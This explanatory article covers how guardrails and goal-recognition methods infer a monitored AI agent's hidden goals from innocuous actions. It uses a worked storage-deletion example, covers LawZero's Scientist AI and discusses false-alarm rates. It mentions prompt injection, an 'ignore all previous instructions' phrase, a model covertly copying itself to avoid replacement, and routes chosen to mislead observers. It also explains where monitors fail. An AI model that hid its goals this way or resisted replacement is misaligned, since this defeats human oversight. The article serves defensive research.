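# Inferring a monitored AI agent's hidden goals from individually innocuous actions

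## Why a single action does not show what it is for

AI agents are computer programs, most of them built around a large language model, that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, changing settings and sending messages, often many times in a row with nobody watching each step. Because these actions can do damage, developers have begun to pair agents with a second system that checks each action before it takes effect. But an agent can reach a harmful result through steps that each look harmless, so the checking system also has to infer the agent's goals from its behaviour.

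In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source platform for AI software, as OpenAI later disclosed. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and Turing Award winner, cited the breach in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) and called autonomous action of this kind the central threat. Bengio and a group of collaborators developed much of the theory of checking agents' actions.

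### Where the check goes

A monitored agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and whose actions another system checks. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a command line, a web browser or the control panel of a cloud service. The language model at the agent's core uses tools only by writing requests, such as a line that names a setting and its new value. Ordinary code around the model carries out each request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. The agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions and what it observed between them.

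Before executing a requested action, the surrounding code passes the request to a harm predictor, which estimates the probability that a specified harm will follow from the action. The guardrail is the rule that the code runs the action only if this estimate is below some threshold. A safety instruction such as "do not destroy company data" has several plausible readings, since it may or may not cover an expired backup. The predictor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers the range of readings first, then estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them.

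Refusing can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through a repair may leave a previously working service broken. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore call for a safe, conservative default action wherever a guardrail controls an agent, to be used when the proposed action looks too risky.

Reactive guardrails filter an agent's current action, while predictive ones also forecast the states that the action could lead to. *SafePred* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, reports that predictive guardrails are better at recognising long-term risks. However, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in two environments and found that giving forecasts more influence over decisions did not make the agents steadily safer and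 could leave more tasks unfinished. Forecasting also requires knowing what the agent has already done and why, because both affect what a request is likely to lead to.

### Tidying the storage

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its cloud storage because old files have piled up and the monthly bill keeps rising. The agent lists the backups, shortens how long the service keeps them, and then requests permission to delete anything in the account.

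These actions need not surprise an administrator. Backups take up space, so an inventory of them is a sensible place to start. Keeping them longer than the company needs costs money. An agent that can delete files in only one folder needs wider permission to tidy the others.

The same three steps would also help someone who wanted to destroy the company's data beyond recovery. The inventory shows where the copies are, the shorter retention period makes them expire without any visible act of deletion, and the wider permission makes it possible to delete the originals. Once the backups have expired, a single command can do permanent damage. Even that command may look like tidying, since the company asked for files to be deleted.

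A guardrail that judged each step by itself would have to either let every step through, because each one is ordinary, or refuse anything that touches backups, which would stop the agent from doing its job. Examining the single step more closely would help only a little, because the request to shorten retention is the same line of text on both readings. Only the way the request relates to the other steps and to the task could distinguish the two.

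### Four explanations of the same record

The agent may be doing only what the company asked. In that case it will use its new permission to delete duplicates and abandoned test files, which will lower the company's bill but leave it somewhat less protected against data loss.

The agent may also be doing the job carelessly. Some carelessness is plain error, such as mistaking a live archive for a dead one, and some comes from the instruction. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper uses the term goal misspecification for cases in which a goal has several interpretations and a system pursues one that people did not intend. The instruction to "tidy" is open to this problem. An agent that in effect frees as much space as possible would readily delete backups. The paper retells the apocryphal story of a nail factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making enormous numbers of tiny, useless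 ones. When the quota changed to weight, the factory made huge nails that were just as useless. Nobody in the story wants to do harm, and a company could lose its data in the same way.

A third explanation is that somebody supplied a harmful purpose. A user with a grudge might describe the job as tidying to make it look innocent. The purpose might also come from text the agent read, through prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants instructions in a file, web page or message, and the agent, which receives both data and orders as text, follows them. A document in the company's own storage could contain an instruction to shorten the retention period and obtain deletion rights, and the person who set the task would not know it was there.

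Finally, the goal may be the agent's own, acquired in training rather than given to it for this task. In goal misgeneralisation, a system acquires a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but different behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues also argue that certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, are likely to emerge because they are useful for almost any other goal. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* cites an experiment in which an AI model, faced with replacement, covertly embedded its code in the system where the new version would run. In the storage account, a comparable goal might be to delete a successor's stored copy amid many routine deletions.

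A hidden goal is an aim that shapes the agent's actions but does not appear in its assigned task or its own statements. It can come from training or from a planted instruction. Carelessness can cause the same loss without any hidden goal, so a harm predictor that looked only for bad intentions would miss part of the danger. The predictor has to estimate how probable each explanation is, given the whole trajectory, and what each would lead to next, but it does not have to choose one.

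### What it means to say that an AI system has a goal

In decision theory, the study of choice, a rational agent is anything that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose the actions that best served those preferences. Bengio and colleagues relax this definition, since real systems meet it only approximately. On this view, to ascribe a goal to an AI system is to give a compact account that predicts what the system will do, which is a much weaker claim than one about its inner life. For example, anyone who knows that a chess program prefers winning to losing can predict a good deal about its moves without reading its code.

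The 2025 paper also offers a test for goal-directedness, which a system meets if it prefers one outcome over another, all else being equal, where nothing beforehand favoured either. A classifier that learns only to match its observations has no such preference, but one that artificially gives one class twice as much weight as another does. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* defines a system as caring about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence the outputs. None of these definitions involves consciousness.

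A goal hypothesis is a possible account of what the agent is trying to bring about, precise enough to predict its actions. For example, "The agent is trying to make the customer records unrecoverable" predicts that the agent will take an interest in backups, retention periods and deletion rights, and little interest in the abandoned test files, even if those take up most of the space. "The agent is up to something" is too vague to be a goal hypothesis because it fits whatever the agent does.

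A record of actions does not contain the intention behind them. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, like thoughts and beliefs, as unobservable, so observers can generally only infer how probable they are. The paper does describe a behavioural sign of intention, which is reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. A guardrail would struggle to use this sign, because one run of three ordinary steps cannot show reliability, and no company will let an agent destroy its data several times to test for it.

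### The Scientist AI proposal

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a harm predictor meant to reason about agents in this way. Its core is a predictor that LawZero intends to train not to pursue goals but to estimate the probability that a statement is true, for example that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

The proposal differs from ordinary language models in its training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including text by people who flatter, deceive or scheme. LawZero would first sort every record into two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place, with no commitment to its truth. The 2026 paper gives the example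 of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The data would contain, as a fact, that the society stated this in 2025. The claim itself would be a separate hypothesis, to which the predictor would probably assign almost no credence based on the rest of the evidence.

The predictor can treat a monitored agent's words the same way. If the agent in the storage example writes that it is shortening the retention period to cut costs, the predictor receives the fact that the agent wrote this. Either a real effort to cut costs or an effort to look harmless could explain the statement. Bengio compares the predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Planted instructions likewise reach the predictor only as evidence that someone wrote them. LawZero therefore expects familiar tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions"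 to lose their effect on the predictor, though it adds that this needs more study. The monitored agent lacks this protection and may still obey planted instructions, so the predictor would have to take that possibility into account.

Training must also reward the predictor only for how well its answers fit a fixed body of data, never for the effects of those answers. The designers call this consequence-invariance. Without it, the predictor could have an incentive to make its own forecasts come true, like the footballer in LawZero's example who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. A guardrail needs this property because a predictor rewarded for outcomes might rate a dangerous action as safe.

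In LawZero's example of the guardrail, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause a harm that the designers have specified, and compares this with the risk if it releases nothing. The estimated risk from releasing the figure is 30%, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the system withholds the answer. For a monitored agent, the system assesses a proposed action instead of an answer. The predictor by design keeps no memory from one query to the next, so the surrounding code must supply the agent's trajectory each time. Otherwise, the predictor will assess the request for deletion rights as if the agent had never touched the backups.

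Scientist AI is not yet a working product. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components, and in September the governments of Canada and Germany awarded the organisation C$300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to give its first demonstrations in 2027 and to use the system first to guard other AI systems. The 2025 proposal suggests adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term, but acknowledges that they are not perfectly reliable.

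The 2026 paper proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. The bound multiplies two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training begins, and the most by which training could increase such a share. The paper argues, but does not prove, that both should be small. To let a difficult harm through, a predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many queries, and nothing in the training signal selects for that pattern. The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice.

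They also state that the safety argument covers only misalignment that arises in the predictor itself. It does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, adversarial queries and prompt injection, honest mistakes from a lack of data or computing power, or agents built on top of the predictor. They say their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. So an honest predictor with no goals could still have too little evidence to tell an agent that is tidying the storage from one that is preparing to wipe it. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues similarly call for more research on how much a guardrail can guarantee, especially when the monitored agent hides its goals.

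## Working backwards from actions to goals

Goal recognition is the field of AI that studies how to infer an agent's goal from its observed actions. The program that makes the inference, called a recogniser, starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. For each goal, it predicts what an agent with that goal would probably do next and compares the prediction with what the agent did. It then raises the probability of the goals whose predictions matched the action well and lowers the probability of the others. It repeats this process for each new action.

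A single action usually fits several goals, and it is informative only if it is more probable under one goal than under another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a restaurant chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs. The eggs could be for a frittata or a soufflé, so an onlooker who considers only those two dishes learns almost nothing from the errand.

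Bayes' rule turns the comparison into arithmetic. Let $g$ be a goal, $a_1, \dots, a_t$ the agent's actions so far, and $h_i$ the history before action $i$, meaning everything the agent had done and observed by then. Then

$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid g, h_i)$$

The prior, $P(g)$, is the probability of the goal before the recogniser has seen any actions, and the posterior, on the left, is its probability afterwards. Each term in the product is a likelihood, the probability that an agent with goal $g$ would take that action at that point. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The recogniser calculates the right-hand side for every goal on the list, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

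Estimating the likelihoods is the hard part of the calculation, because someone has to work out what an agent with a given goal would do.

### Planning in reverse

*Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional approach to goal recognition, which matched observed actions against a plan library, a stock of known plans for each goal. This approach could not match actions to a plan that was missing from the library.

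*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that takes a goal and a description of the available actions and searches for the best sequence of actions that reaches the goal. When all actions are weighted equally, as they normally are, the best plan is the shortest. For each candidate goal, the method compares the length of the shortest plan with the length of the shortest plan that also contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. The goal stays on the list only if the two lengths are equal.

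In one example, six lettered blocks are stacked, and an agent intends to rebuild them into a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". An observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 moves. Only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes all three observed actions, so it is the only goal left.

This method filters goals without weighing them, and it assumes a perfect agent. A single wasted move can eliminate the true goal. The following year, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the filter with probabilities. For each goal $G$, a planner now finds the cheapest plan that complies with the observations $O$ and the cheapest plan that does not. Where $\Delta$ is the cost of the complying plan minus the cost of the other, and $\beta$ is a positive constant,

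$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\text{not } O \mid G)} = e^{-\beta \Delta}$$

If the goal would be harder to reach without the observed actions, $\Delta$ is negative and the goal strongly predicts those actions. If the observed actions are a detour, $\Delta$ is positive and the goal becomes less probable, but a wasted move no longer rules it out.

They illustrate this with an agent that crosses an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals, A to F. A straight move costs 1 and a diagonal one costs $\sqrt{2}$. The agent ends at E, but its path is not a shortest path to any goal, so the 2009 method would have rejected all six. After six steps, the lowest-cost path to A that fits the agent's moves so far costs $7 + 3\sqrt{2}$, or about 11.2, while the lowest-cost path that does not fit them costs $1 + 5\sqrt{2}$, or about 8.1. The difference is about 3.2 for A but only about 0.8 for C. With equal priors and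 $\beta = 1$, C is therefore about seven and a half times as probable as A. Over the whole walk, A, B and C lead until the third step, C and D are ahead after the seventh, and only E remains likely after the eleventh.

Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that the calculation takes a shortcut by considering only the best plan of each kind and ignoring how many equally good plans there are. Suppose a goal has four equally good plans and only one of them fits the observations. An agent with no preference among the four would produce the observed actions a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a probability of a half. A loose task such as tidying has many equally good plans, so the shortcut would exaggerate how well the task explains any particular plan. A suspicious sequence would then look more ordinary than it is.

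### Choosing actions by their value

Baker and colleagues, cognitive scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same inversion to explain how people understand one another. Their paper opens with a woman who is walking down the street, then stops, turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind about her destination, or finished an errand that an onlooker did not notice. The researchers use the term "inverse planning" for inferring goals from behaviour. The onlooker assumes that people plan sensibly and asks which goal would make the behaviour sensible.

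Inverse planning needs a probability for every single action. The usual choice is the Boltzmann rule, also called softmax:

$$P(a \mid g, h) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(h,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(h,a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(h,a)$ is the value of action $a$ for goal $g$, meaning how well the agent can expect to do on $g$ if it takes $a$ now and plans sensibly afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions the agent could have taken. Actions that serve the goal better are more probable, but worse ones remain possible.

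The constant $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent picks the best action. Suppose three actions have values of 3, 2 and 0. If $\beta$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, so each action has a probability of one third. If $\beta$ is 1, the best action has a probability of about 71% and the worst about 4%. If $\beta$ is 5, the best action's probability is above 99%. A recogniser that assumes a high $\beta$ therefore treats small deviations as strong evidence about the agent's goal, which is dangerous if the agent is merely clumsy.

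Baker and colleagues tested the idea by showing people animated figures moving through simple mazes. Participants judged a figure's goal along the way or in retrospect, or predicted what the figure would do next. The researchers concluded that people's goal inferences, at least in this simple setting, are approximately rational as the model defines it. They also compared versions of the model in which a figure could change its goal midway or pursue subgoals. The formula at the start of this section assumes one goal throughout, which would be wrong for an agent that reads a planted instruction halfway through a job. The candidates for such an agent have to include sequences of goals, such as "tidy until step 40, then destroy the backups".

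### The storage account in numbers

The agent in the storage example could have an honest goal, only to tidy, or a destructive one, to make the company's data unrecoverable. Suppose that one tidying job in a thousand hides the destructive goal, so its prior probability is 0.001. This prior and the likelihoods below are invented for illustration. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the action is under the destructive goal than under the honest one.

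| Action | Likelihood if honest | Likelihood if destructive | Likelihood ratio | Probability of destructive goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the backups | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Shortens the retention period | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests permission to delete anything | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 | 16.7% |

For the destructive goal, the prior times the three likelihoods is 0.001 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.00012. For the honest goal, it is 0.999 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.04, or about 0.0006. The posterior probability of the destructive goal is its share of the total, about 0.167. The three likelihood ratios are 2, 10, and 10, so the sequence is 200 times as probable from a destructive agent as from an honest one.

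Even after evidence this strong, the agent is probably honest, because honest agents are far more common. In a million tidying jobs, 1,000 agents have the destructive goal, and 120 of them take these three steps. About 600 of the 999,000 honest agents take the same steps, which is five times as many. The chance that an agent taking these steps has the destructive goal is therefore about one in six. Whether that justifies a refusal depends on how bad the harm would be.

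The result also depends heavily on the prior, which nobody knows precisely. The same three steps would raise the probability of the destructive goal to only 2% if one job in 10,000 hid it, but to 67% if one in 100 did.

### Inferring beliefs along with goals

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to find a good restaurant by watching where a friend goes. Following the friend makes sense only if the friend is hungry and knows a good place. If the friend walks past every restaurant on the street, they may have already eaten or may not know that one of them is good, and the observer can't tell which from the walk alone.

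The recogniser therefore has to score combinations of goals and beliefs. Ying and colleagues multiply three probabilities: the prior probability of the goal, the probability that the agent would hold certain beliefs given what it could observe, and the probability of each action given that goal and those beliefs. The action probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule, but the recogniser calculates the cost of each plan from the situation the agent believes it is in, which may not be the real one. They tested the model with a treasure-hunt game in which players could pay a small cost to watch another player who knew where a useful object was. The model's predictions of how long people would keep watching had a correlation of 0.83 with their behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Baker and colleagues had avoided having to infer beliefs by assuming that the agent sees everything, so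 that its beliefs always match its surroundings.

In the storage account, beliefs distinguish a careless agent from a destructive one. An agent that wants to destroy data and knows that an archive is in use will delete it, but so will an agent that wants to save money and thinks the archive is unused. The trajectory can help to tell them apart. An honest mistake is less probable if the agent had just read in a file that the archive was in use, but it remains a good explanation if the agent never opened such a file.

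### How early a recogniser can tell

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, measured how well a program can infer goals when beliefs may be false. They simulated pedestrians with stable preferences who walk to one of 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat and places to attend classes. All the destinations are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed, and will then choose another. They gave the program part of a walk and some earlier walks by the same pedestrian, and asked it to name the destination. They trained it on 2,040 walks for which the simulator supplied the true preferences, beliefs and goals.

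On the standard test of 480 walks, the best learned model predicted the right destination 13.9% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36.3% at the halfway point and 55.6% at the end. A blind guess would be right about 4% of the time. A method that ignored the current walk and always predicted the pedestrian's most frequent destination was right 12.3% of the time, so seeing the first tenth of the path improved very little on knowing the pedestrian's habits.

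The learned model's accuracy at the end of the path understates what a complete path can reveal. The model averages over all the steps it has seen, which dilutes the one in which the pedestrian arrives, and its accuracy was slightly higher at nine tenths of the path. Doering and colleagues also ran a Bayesian inverse planner whose likelihoods matched the way the simulated pedestrians moved. It reached 93.1% accuracy at the end of the path but only 34.8% at the halfway point, slightly less than the learned model. Even with a nearly correct account of how the agent moves, the planner was usually wrong at halfway because half a walk still fits several destinations. The halfway figure is more relevant to a guardrail, which has to decide before the damage is done.

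Beliefs were harder to recover than goals. In the study, the model's F1 score for identifying the places that a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed was about 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a program's identifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Removing beliefs from the model changed its accuracy at inferring destinations by less than one percentage point. Monitors may still need to infer beliefs, though, because an agent's belief may be all that distinguishes an accident from sabotage.

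An older test gave far better results on a task closer to monitoring. Ramírez and Geffner simulated a hacker who might break into, vandalise or steal from a set of servers, with 15 candidate goals on average. When their program was given only a tenth of the hacker's actions, the true goal was always among those it ranked highest, with an average of 1.8 goals tied for first place. Once it had at least half the actions, it always ranked the true goal first, with no ties. But the simulated hackers always followed an optimal plan, which suited the method. Every candidate goal was also an attack, so the test didn't measure whether the program could tell a hacker from a harmless visitor.

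### Agents that do not plan as the model assumes

Real agents have habits, which can help an observer infer their goals. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home either for a grocery shop to the north-east or for work to the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally short, and this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. One morning the person sets off due east. A recogniser that assumes only efficient walking gives the shop and the workplace the same probability, since east is a good start towards both. An observer who knows the person's usual route to the shop would think work more likely.

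For each candidate goal, GRAIL takes recordings of an agent pursuing that goal, however imperfectly, and trains a policy to imitate them. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Given a new trajectory, GRAIL compares the agent's actions with what each policy would have done and picks the goal whose policy matches them best.

Elhadad and colleagues recreated the park problem on a small grid with two goals. With 20% to 40% of the path visible, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. GRAQL, an earlier method that learns by trial and error how best to reach each goal, scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which is no better than chance. In another test, the agents made pointless turns before every move. With six candidate goals and 10% of the path visible, GRAQL scored 0.31 and the versions of GRAIL scored between 0.42 and 0.47. With 30% visible,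 GRAQL scored 0.57 and the versions of GRAIL between 0.77 and 0.84. But when the agents took perfect shortest paths to one of two goals, GRAQL did slightly better with 10% of the path visible, scoring 0.80 against 0.73 for the best version of GRAIL.

Habits could also change the result in the storage account example. Some AI agents may ask for broad permissions to avoid having to ask again. If honest agents with this habit requested account-wide deletion rights in 40% of tidying jobs instead of 4%, the likelihood ratio for that step would fall from 10 to 1, and the probability of the destructive goal would end at 2% instead of 17%. A company could estimate that rate from its logs of ordinary work. It would have far fewer recordings of the same agent destroying data on purpose and would probably have to stage them, but the agent might behave differently in a staged case than in a real one.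 A harm predictor also needs a calibrated probability, whereas GRAIL returns the best-matching goal.

Published accuracy figures may depend on testing with a convenient kind of agent. Most researchers in the field test their recognisers on the same few collections of problems, all produced by planning programs that search in similar ways. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, instead generated five different plans for each goal. They tested a recogniser that relies on landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a goal must meet. In one block-stacking problem with four candidate goals, the recogniser identified the right goal from only one plan in five when given half the actions of each plan.

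Across the whole set, when the recogniser saw half the actions, 90% of its selections counted as correct if it had to succeed on at least one of the five plans, but only 54% did if it had to succeed on all five. With a tenth of the actions visible, the figures were 57% and 13%. With every action visible, they were 95% and 93%. So a recogniser can look reliable on one route to a goal and fail on another that is just as good, especially when it has seen few of the actions.

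An agent might also choose its route with the observer in mind. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) have a robot estimate how a person would interpret its actions and then pick a plan that makes its goal obvious, though that plan is usually less efficient. They note that other researchers have built planners that mislead the observer instead. Doering and colleagues assume that agents don't do this, because deliberately misleading routes would break the link between intention and behaviour on which their method depends.

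### When the true goal is not on the list

All of these methods choose from a list of candidate goals written in advance. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) notes that the standard definition of the task assumes the true goal is one of the candidates. That assumption is reasonable for a pedestrian with 24 possible destinations, but an agent with access to a company's cloud account could be trying to do almost anything.

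Leaving out a goal distorts the probabilities of all the others. Suppose the list for the storage account also includes the careless goal of freeing as much space as possible, whatever the files are. Its prior is 0.05, taken from the honest goal's share, and its likelihoods for the three steps are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. After the three steps, the careless goal has a probability of about 69%, the honest one 26% and the destructive one 5%. The destructive goal was three times as probable without the careless goal on the list only because the list had no better explanation for the agent's interest in backups.

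Omitting the destructive goal is worse. With only the honest and careless goals on the list, their probabilities come out at about 28% and 72%. These add up to 100%, so there is no sign that a goal is missing. If the agent is in fact destructive, further evidence will not help, because no action can raise the probability of a goal that is not on the list.

Adding a catch-all hypothesis of "something else", which treats every available action as equally likely, will usually fail to expose a destructive plan made of ordinary steps. If 50 actions are available at each step, the catch-all assigns each a probability of 0.02, and the three steps together a probability of 0.000008. Under the honest goal, the three steps have a probability of 0.0006, which is 75 times higher. The catch-all would become more likely if the agent did something bizarre, but it becomes less likely here because honest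 agents take each of the three steps now and then.

The recogniser therefore needs specific new hypotheses. Elhadad and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar behaviour and generating new candidates during observation, but leave both to future work. Doering and colleagues also leave open how a program could discover new categories of goals from data.

Language models are a natural source of candidate goals because they have learned from large amounts of text about what people do and why. A harm predictor could give a language model the assigned task, the agent's permissions and a description of the account, and prompt it for a range of purposes the agent might have, including careless and malicious ones. For each purpose, the model would write down what the agent should do next. It could then estimate the likelihood of each real action under each purpose, either by outputting a number or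 through the probability it assigns to the text of the command. If every purpose predicted the actions poorly, the predictor would prompt the model for more.

Research has so far made more progress on ranking candidate goals than on proposing them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) has language models rank a supplied, finite list of candidate goals based on a sequence of actions. Good results would not show how often a model generates the right goal without a list.

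A model that proposes goals after seeing the actions can also fit them too closely. The hypothesis "the agent wants to list the backups, shorten the retention period and request deletion rights" predicts all three steps with certainty. That makes them more than 1,600 times as probable as under the honest goal, but the hypothesis only restates the actions without explaining them. Every possible sequence of actions has a hypothesis like this, so each one should get a tiny prior probability, which a language model may not give it. It is safer to collect the hypotheses before the model sees any of the actions, and to judge any it adds later only on what the agent does next.

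## How evidence accumulates and what behaviour cannot reveal

In the storage account, the three steps had likelihood ratios of 2, 10 and 10. Most steps in a real trajectory would be far less informative, with ratios close to 1. Weak evidence can still add up, and it does so faster when agents with the two goals behave more differently.

### Adding up weak clues

The log-odds of a hypothesis with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Even odds are 0 on this scale, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 is about −9.2. If the only candidates are a destructive goal $g_1$ and an honest goal $g_0$, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

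$$\ln\frac{P(g_1 \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)}{P(g_0 \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)} = \ln\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{P(a_i \mid g_1,h_i)}{P(a_i \mid g_0,h_i)}$$

Each step adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, measured in nats, to the log-odds of the hidden goal. In the storage account, the log-odds start at −6.9 and the three steps add 0.7, 2.3 and 2.3. The total is −1.6, which corresponds to the 16.7% probability calculated earlier. A step that is more probable under the honest goal than under the hidden one lowers the total.

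The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the average gain per step. If $P_1(a)$ and $P_0(a)$ are the probabilities that a destructive and an honest agent take action $a$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_a P_1(a)\,\ln\frac{P_1(a)}{P_0(a)}$$

It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the agent is destructive. It is zero if the two goals predict exactly the same behaviour and positive otherwise.

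Suppose that 30% of a destructive agent's steps involve backups, compared with 17% of an honest agent's. A step that involves backups then adds 0.57 nats to the log-odds that the agent is destructive, and any other step subtracts 0.17. On average, the log-odds rise by about 0.05 nats a step if the agent is destructive, even though most of its steps count as evidence of honesty, and fall by about 0.04 nats a step if it is honest.

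At an average of 0.05 nats of evidence per step, a prior of 1 in 10,000 reaches even odds after about 184 steps, which is the natural log of 10,000 (about 9.2) divided by 0.05. Another 184 steps would raise the probability to 99.99%. A prior a hundred times smaller would need only 92 more steps to reach even odds. Individual results vary around these averages. In the backup example, after 184 steps, chance alone would spread the probabilities for about two thirds of destructive agents between roughly 1% and 99%.

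*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives this rate for any set of competing theories. It also proves that the probability of the true theory approaches 1 as observations accumulate, provided that the true theory's prior is above zero, no two theories predict exactly the same data, and the observations are independent draws from one distribution. An agent's actions are not independent, because each depends on what the agent has already done.

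### One clue counted many times

Scoring each step in isolation and then adding up the scores causes an error when the steps depend on each other. The harm predictor avoids this error if it calculates each likelihood from the whole history, as the formula requires.

Suppose the storage account has five folders, each with its own retention setting, and the agent shortens all five. The first change has a likelihood ratio of 10. The other four have ratios close to 1, because any agent that has decided to shorten retention, for whatever reason, will probably do so everywhere. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the probability of the destructive goal should rise to about 1%. A predictor that treated the five changes as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 100,000 and arrive at about 99%.

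*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by estimating a single likelihood ratio for the whole record so far. The method starts from a verifier, a model that scores each step of an agent's work by how likely the agent is to succeed. It then uses a few hundred finished runs to estimate how much more probable a given sequence of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones. Several low scores in a row therefore count as evidence of failure only to the extent that such sequences were more common in past failures than in past successes.

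HotpotQA is a set of questions that require several pieces of information. On these questions, a monitor that stopped the agent whenever the raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of the failing runs but also stopped 60% of the successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. The failures in these tests were wrong answers. To detect hidden goals this way, a developer would need a few hundred recorded runs, including enough from agents known to have such goals.

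Consulting several models about the same step can also count one clue many times, because the models may share blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges, made from five models with two prompts each, decide which of two answers was better. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the judges provide about as much independent information as

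$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges whose errors are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the figure above 5.

More accurate judges still shared errors. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that even with an unlimited number of judges, a method that assumes independence remains worse than one that models the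 shared errors.

These experiments tested several judges on one question, but a monitor that uses the same model to judge every step has a similar weakness. If the model misunderstands what a retention period is, it will misread every step that changes one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 trajectory in 10,000 is hostile, and a monitor flags 99% of hostile trajectories and 1% of honest ones. A million trajectories include 100 hostile ones, of which the monitor flags 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

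In general, if a share $\pi$ of trajectories is hostile, and the monitor flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the honest ones, the share of its alarms that are right, called its precision, is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Bayes' rule applies again, with the alarm as the evidence. An alarm is 99 times as probable from a hostile trajectory as from an honest one, so it adds 4.6 nats to the log-odds that the trajectory is hostile. That raises them from −9.2 to −4.6, a probability of about 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 10,000 honest trajectories.

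Tests often hide this problem because bad runs are far more common in them than in real use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on runs of which 87% were failures, and warns that at realistic failure rates most flags would be false alarms. To account for this problem, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misconduct, uses the formula above to recalculate precision for a realistic share of malicious runs.

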